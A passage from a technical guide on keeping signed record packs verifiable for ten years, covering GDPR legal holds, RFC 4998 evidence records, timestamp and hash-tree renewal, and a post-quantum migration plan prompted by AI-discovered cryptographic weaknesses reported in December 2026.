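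A hold does not automatically override the GDPR. If a US court orders the company to preserve its records, the company cannot use the exception for legal obligations, which covers only obligations under EU or member state law. It would have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead. It should limit the hold to the disputed orders and the evidence needed to understand them.

### What to store with a pack

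A file can survive for ten years and still be impossible to check. The certificate authority may have stopped publishing the status of an expired certificate, or the checking program may no longer run. The company should collect the following while everything still works:

| Item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Names and versions of the algorithms and formats, including the rule for which fields the hash covers | a later program computes different hashes for genuine records |
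| Public keys, their periods of validity and independent evidence of who owned them | nobody can tell whose signatures these are |
| The timestamping authority's certificates, up to the one that the verifier trusts | the verifier cannot check the timestamp |
| Signed revocation data from the time of each signature and timestamp | nobody can show that the key was valid then |
| The provider's entry in the EU's official list of qualified providers | the company has difficulty proving that the timestamp was qualified |
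| Source code of the checking program, the libraries it uses and test files with known results | the records survive, but no available program can read them |
| The original documents, and the salts for any hidden fields | hashes survive with nothing to compare them with |

The documents and salts are subject to the erasure rules, so the company may have to delete some of them earlier. It should keep copies of the rest in at least two places and repeat the offline test of the pack once a year.

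Keeping these items does not strengthen an old algorithm. If someone discovers how to forge a timestamping authority's signatures, they can produce a new token dated 2026 that looks as valid as the original. The company therefore has to renew the timestamp before that happens.

### RFC 4998 evidence records

RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007), is a proposed internet standard for this kind of renewal. Its evidence records are proofs that particular files existed by a certain date, rather than entries about an agent's actions, and an archive can renew them repeatedly. They use hash trees, so one timestamp can protect many files.

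Suppose the company has four finished packs. The archive software hashes each pack, combines the hashes in a tree and gets a timestamp, T1, for the root:

```
h1 = H(pack 1), and likewise h2, h3, h4
a    = H(h1 and h2, in ascending order)
b    = H(h3 and h4, in ascending order)
root = H(a and b, in ascending order)
T1   = timestamp for root
```

The evidence record for pack 1 contains h1, h2, b and T1. A verifier hashes the pack, computes a and then the root, and compares the root with the one in T1. The software sorts the hashes at every step, so the verifier doesn't need to know which hash goes on the left.

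Unlike the tree inside the pack, this one has no prefixes and does not record the order of its entries. Neither difference matters much for finished packs, because 64 bytes of hash output don't form a valid ZIP archive and each pack's manifest contains its date. The company should build this tree around its packs and leave the tree of 10,000 records unchanged.

**Timestamp renewal** is for when the signature on T1 may become unreliable, either because its algorithm is weakening or because the authority's certificate is about to expire. The software hashes T1 and gets a second timestamp:

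```
T2 = timestamp for H(T1)
```

The new timestamp, T2, shows that the old one, T1, existed before anyone could forge it. The software uses the same hash function as before and does not need to read the packs. It can also put many old timestamps into a new tree. If the company timestamps one tree a day, a single timestamp on the new tree can renew all 3,650 timestamps from ten years.

**Hash-tree renewal** is for when the hash function itself is at risk. The software chooses a new function, written here as H′, and reads every pack again:

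```
d  = H′(pack 1)
s  = H′(all earlier timestamps for pack 1 and their hash lists, in order)
n1 = H′(d ‖ s)
```

The value n1 becomes an entry in a new tree, whose root gets a new timestamp, T3. Combining d and s ties the pack to its earlier timestamps while the old hash function still reliably links the two.

The software has to read the packs themselves because if two different packs had the same SHA-256 hash, any new hash computed from the old one would also be the same for both. Ten years of daily packs at 6 MB each come to about 22 GB, which takes minutes to read.

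The company can't rehash content it has erased. It can rehash the record for the erased price, but that record only ever contained the price's salted SHA-256 hash. If the supplier produces the price and the salt after the renewal, that part of the proof still depends on SHA-256.

In 2036, a verifier would check such an evidence record from the beginning:

1. Hash the pack with SHA-256 and confirm that it leads to T1.
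2. Confirm that T2 covers T1, and that T1's signature was still reliable at the time of T2.
3. Hash the pack and its earlier timestamps with the new function and confirm that they lead to T3.
4. Confirm that SHA-256 and T2's signature were both still reliable at the time of T3.
5. Confirm that T3 is reliable today.

A pack can still be verified in 2036 even if all its older algorithms are broken by then, provided each renewal happened before the algorithm it replaced was broken. The verifier therefore needs to know roughly when each older algorithm became unsafe, as well as which algorithms are safe now.

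### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

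The statement names no algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that it does not reveal whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. Ed25519 is based on elliptic curves, so the statement does not show whether it is broken. The same is true of SHA-256, which is a different kind of algorithm. The statement therefore gives the supplier no grounds to dismiss the company's pack.

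The Rupture Brief reports that three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat from the discoveries. But in a separate notice the same day, the agency called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

The two companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. This is a problem for archives, because a verifier judging an old signature needs to know when forgery became possible. A weakness that has always existed does not invalidate every old signature, since a forger has to know about it first. But somebody may know about it months or years before the public does, so a company that waits for an official announcement before renewing its timestamps may be too late.

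The companies' advice to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner therefore applies to archives too, but the choice of algorithm matters. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, published in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. The purchasing company should choose a finished NIST standard, such as ML-DSA-65, and keep the old Ed25519 signature beside the new one. If a pack needs only one signature, the company could also add SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA. SLH-DSA signatures are longer, but that hardly matters when a pack needs only one.

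Yamakawa likewise recommends preparing to use old and new signatures together. When operators introduce a new algorithm, they should sign with both for at least six months, and give at least 12 months' notice before they stop using the old one. Verifiers have to support every algorithm in the chain they are checking. He justifies this preparation by citing the risk that attackers will collect data now and decrypt it later. But that risk applies to a pack's encrypted contents, and new signatures don't reduce it. The danger for signatures is that someone will forge them later.

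### A ten-year plan for an Ed25519 pack

Suppose the purchasing company signed its pack with Ed25519 in December 2026 and has a legal reason to keep it until December 2036. Its schedule might look like this:

| When | What the company does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | adds an ML-DSA-65 signature, gets a qualified timestamp for the whole pack and saves the items listed above | all the algorithms are still in general use |
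| As early as possible in 2027 | renews the timestamp with an authority that uses post-quantum signatures, if one is available | the first timestamp probably relies on RSA or elliptic curves |
| Every year | tests the pack offline, and reviews certificate expiry dates and security warnings | some renewals have a deadline |
| Before a timestamp's certificate expires or its algorithm weakens | renews the timestamp | the next timestamp has to come before forgery is possible |
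| At the first serious doubt about SHA-256 | reads every pack again and rebuilds the tree with SHA3-256 | SHA-3 has a different internal design |
| December 2036 | checks for legal holds and open disputes, then deletes the pack and its backups | the reason for keeping the data has ended |

If no authority offers post-quantum timestamps in 2027, the company can submit the pack's hash to several independent services in the meantime. An attacker would then have to defeat all of them.

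The company will probably still have to keep the pack after its signature algorithm is no longer approved. Yamakawa reports that NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms by 2030 and disallow them by 2035, a year before the company may delete the pack. After the December announcement, those dates look like the latest sensible deadline for finishing renewal, so the work would need to start earlier.

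A checking program should also accept an old Ed25519 signature if an unbroken series of timestamps shows that it existed while Ed25519 was still secure. If the program rejected every Ed25519 signature starting in 2035, it would reject the company's genuine records too.

Attacks on hash functions usually leave more time to renew, because finding a collision is much easier than matching the hash of an existing document. Researchers have produced collisions for MD5, an older hash function, since 2004, but nobody has published a practical way to replace an existing document with another that has the same MD5 hash. So a collision attack on SHA-256 in 2033 would not immediately let the company replace a record from 2026. The company should still renew at once, because attacks tend to improve.

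The supplier can't rely on the company to renew the evidence, since the company may benefit if it expires. The supplier should renew its own small pack from its own archive. A new timestamp over that pack shows that its records and proofs existed before anyone could have forged them.

### Why signing again after a break is not enough

Suppose the company renews nothing. In 2031, somebody publishes a method for forging both Ed25519 signatures and the signatures of the timestamping authority. The company signs its whole archive again in 2032 with ML-DSA-65 and gets a new timestamp. By then, the archive might contain either of these versions of record 4,000:

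| | Genuine record from 2026 | Record forged in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €480 | €400 |
| Date in the record | 16 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Ed25519 signature | valid | valid |
| Timestamp dated 2026 | valid | valid |
| ML-DSA-65 signature from 2032 | valid | valid |
| What the new timestamp proves | the record existed in 2032 | the record existed in 2032 |

The new signature shows that the company vouched for the record in 2032, and the new timestamp shows that the record existed by then. Neither provides evidence about the five years before. A stronger algorithm doesn't help, because the company could have applied it to the forged record too.

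Evidence from before the break can still settle the question if it does not depend on the broken signatures. The supplier may have a copy of the 2026 root in an email archive that the company can't alter, or the root may be in a public blockchain or a printed newspaper. As long as SHA-256 still prevents anyone from finding a second record with the same hash, only the genuine record will lead to that root. If SHA-256 no longer prevents this, the root can't distinguish the genuine record from a forged one, and the supplier needs a full copy of the record kept since 2026 by someone outside the company.
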